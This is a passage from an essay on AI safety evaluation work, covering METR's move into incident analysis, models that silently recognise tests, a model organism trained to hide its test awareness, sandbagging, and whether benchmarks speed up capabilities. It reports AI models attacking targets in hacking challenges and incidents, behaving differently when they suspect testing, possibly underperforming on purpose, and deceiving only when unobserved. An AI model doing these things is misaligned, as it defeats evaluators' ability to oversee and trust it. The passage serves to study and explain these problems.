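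METR changed more, and by 2026 it was investigating why agents misbehave as well as measuring what they can do. That August, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published an investigation of how AI agents had reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UK AISI then agreed to share its transcripts of the Mythos 5 attack with METR for an independent review. Järviniemi and colleagues describe METR as an "evaluation and incident analysis organisation", and METR's job adverts also reflect this change.

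METR still publishes time horizons and tests new models' capabilities before release, and its project list doesn't show how many staff have changed what they work on. Still, the critics' complaint is weaker for someone who joined in 2026 than for someone who joined in 2023, when building tests of autonomy was most of the job. The 2023 hire may also have spent three years learning how agents behave, which is good preparation for investigating their failures.

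### Models that notice the test

Evaluators also need alignment research, because their results are becoming hard to interpret. Models increasingly recognise tests, and their outputs may not show when they do.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two Claude models, taken from Anthropic's documentation. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. But the share of tests in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who had read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

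The same difficulty affects the 100 hacking challenges. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose, it was at least partly right in 45% of cases. Later Anthropic models attacked far less and were much more suspicious, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or the models had become better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fake, so its attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real target.

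*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) presents scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. The study dates from April 2026, and newer models may be better at telling the difference.

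Researchers can also use interpretability to look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with recognising a test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. An evaluator who had only watched the unaltered model would have overestimated its safety.

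Interpretability methods can't yet reliably show whether a model has silently recognised a particular test. To check a tool for detecting this, researchers need to know whether the model thought it was being tested on each prompt, but asking the model changes the situation. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and not to mention this in its reasoning. It produced the sign 99.7% of the time on a standard set of exam questions and 14.8% of the time on a collection of real users' conversations.

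They then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's internal activity. They tested ten simple detectors, 22 measurements based on a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activity. None worked reliably. The sign is an imperfect label, since the model used it in only 5% of cases on a well-known set of harmful requests, even though those are also tests. But the model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as the format of an exam question, so prediction should have been fairly easy.

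Capability tests have a similar weakness. If a model could recognise a test and chose to do badly, its answers would look the same as those of a model that lacked the ability. Evaluators have to assume this isn't happening or find evidence beyond the answers. As models improve, the value of evaluation (*E*) therefore comes to depend on progress in interpretability, and hiring too many people away from interpretability would make evaluation less useful. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the two kinds of work as separate.

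### Can measuring a capability help to create it?

Machine learning researchers have long used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to find out which ideas work. A better benchmark may therefore help companies build more capable AI, and *S* would have to be weighed against that harm. Quinn raised this worry when arguing about what charities should fund, and it has come up repeatedly in forum discussions.

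In one of these, a researcher had designed a game to test what language models can do. A critic replied that anyone who makes such a game is probably contributing to capabilities and isn't doing alignment. The researcher agreed that the game wasn't alignment work, and planned to move to alignment after the experiment, but thought that measuring a capability was importantly different from improving it. The researcher conceded that measurements might motivate improvements, but said that without them people wouldn't know what the models could do.

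Another exchange, about a benchmark of difficult academic questions, produced a more useful distinction, based on whether companies would want to improve the ability being tested. One participant said that benchmarks had been a core way to improve AI for over ten years, and that people who wanted to work on alignment should leave them to others. A second participant replied that decision-makers badly need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, and that AI developers have little reason to train their models to be good at either. The second participant was much less comfortable with tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The first then limited the objection to abilities that companies would want to improve.

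By that standard, METR's time horizon is one of the riskier measures, because it tests software engineering and machine learning, which companies want their models to do well. Keeping the tasks private stops companies from training on them directly, but companies can still compete over the ranking. METR's effect is probably small, though, because AI companies were already spending heavily on coding agents and had customers who would tell them when an agent failed. Nobody appears to have measured how much, if at all, METR's chart sped them up.

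Open Philanthropy took the risk of accelerating AI seriously. While it was funding studies of language models' capabilities in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, surveyed people about that risk. Her survey recorded informed opinion but couldn't measure any acceleration.

One sceptic of capability testing worried less about acceleration than about what would happen after a bad result. The sceptic thought nobody had a workable plan for responding if a model proved dangerous, and expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down. The sceptic thought it would be better to start work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities and use evaluations to check whether companies kept to them.

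Alignment tests can also cause harm when companies use them as training targets. A company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test for deception may produce an honest model, or one that deceives only when it thinks nobody is checking. Apollo and OpenAI tried to reduce this danger by testing models in environments unlike the ones used for training. If companies start training on the tests, evaluators will have to spend more of their time building replacements.

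The prestige Habryka complained of may also harm alignment research indirectly, by influencing what newcomers choose to study. A student who sees time horizons in the news may well decide that measuring them is what safety researchers do. But prestige also attracts people who had never considered AI safety, and applicants to MATS showed no special preference for evaluation. If newcomers did choose evaluation for its prestige, the loss to alignment would depend on whether they later moved on from it, as the researcher with the game intended to.
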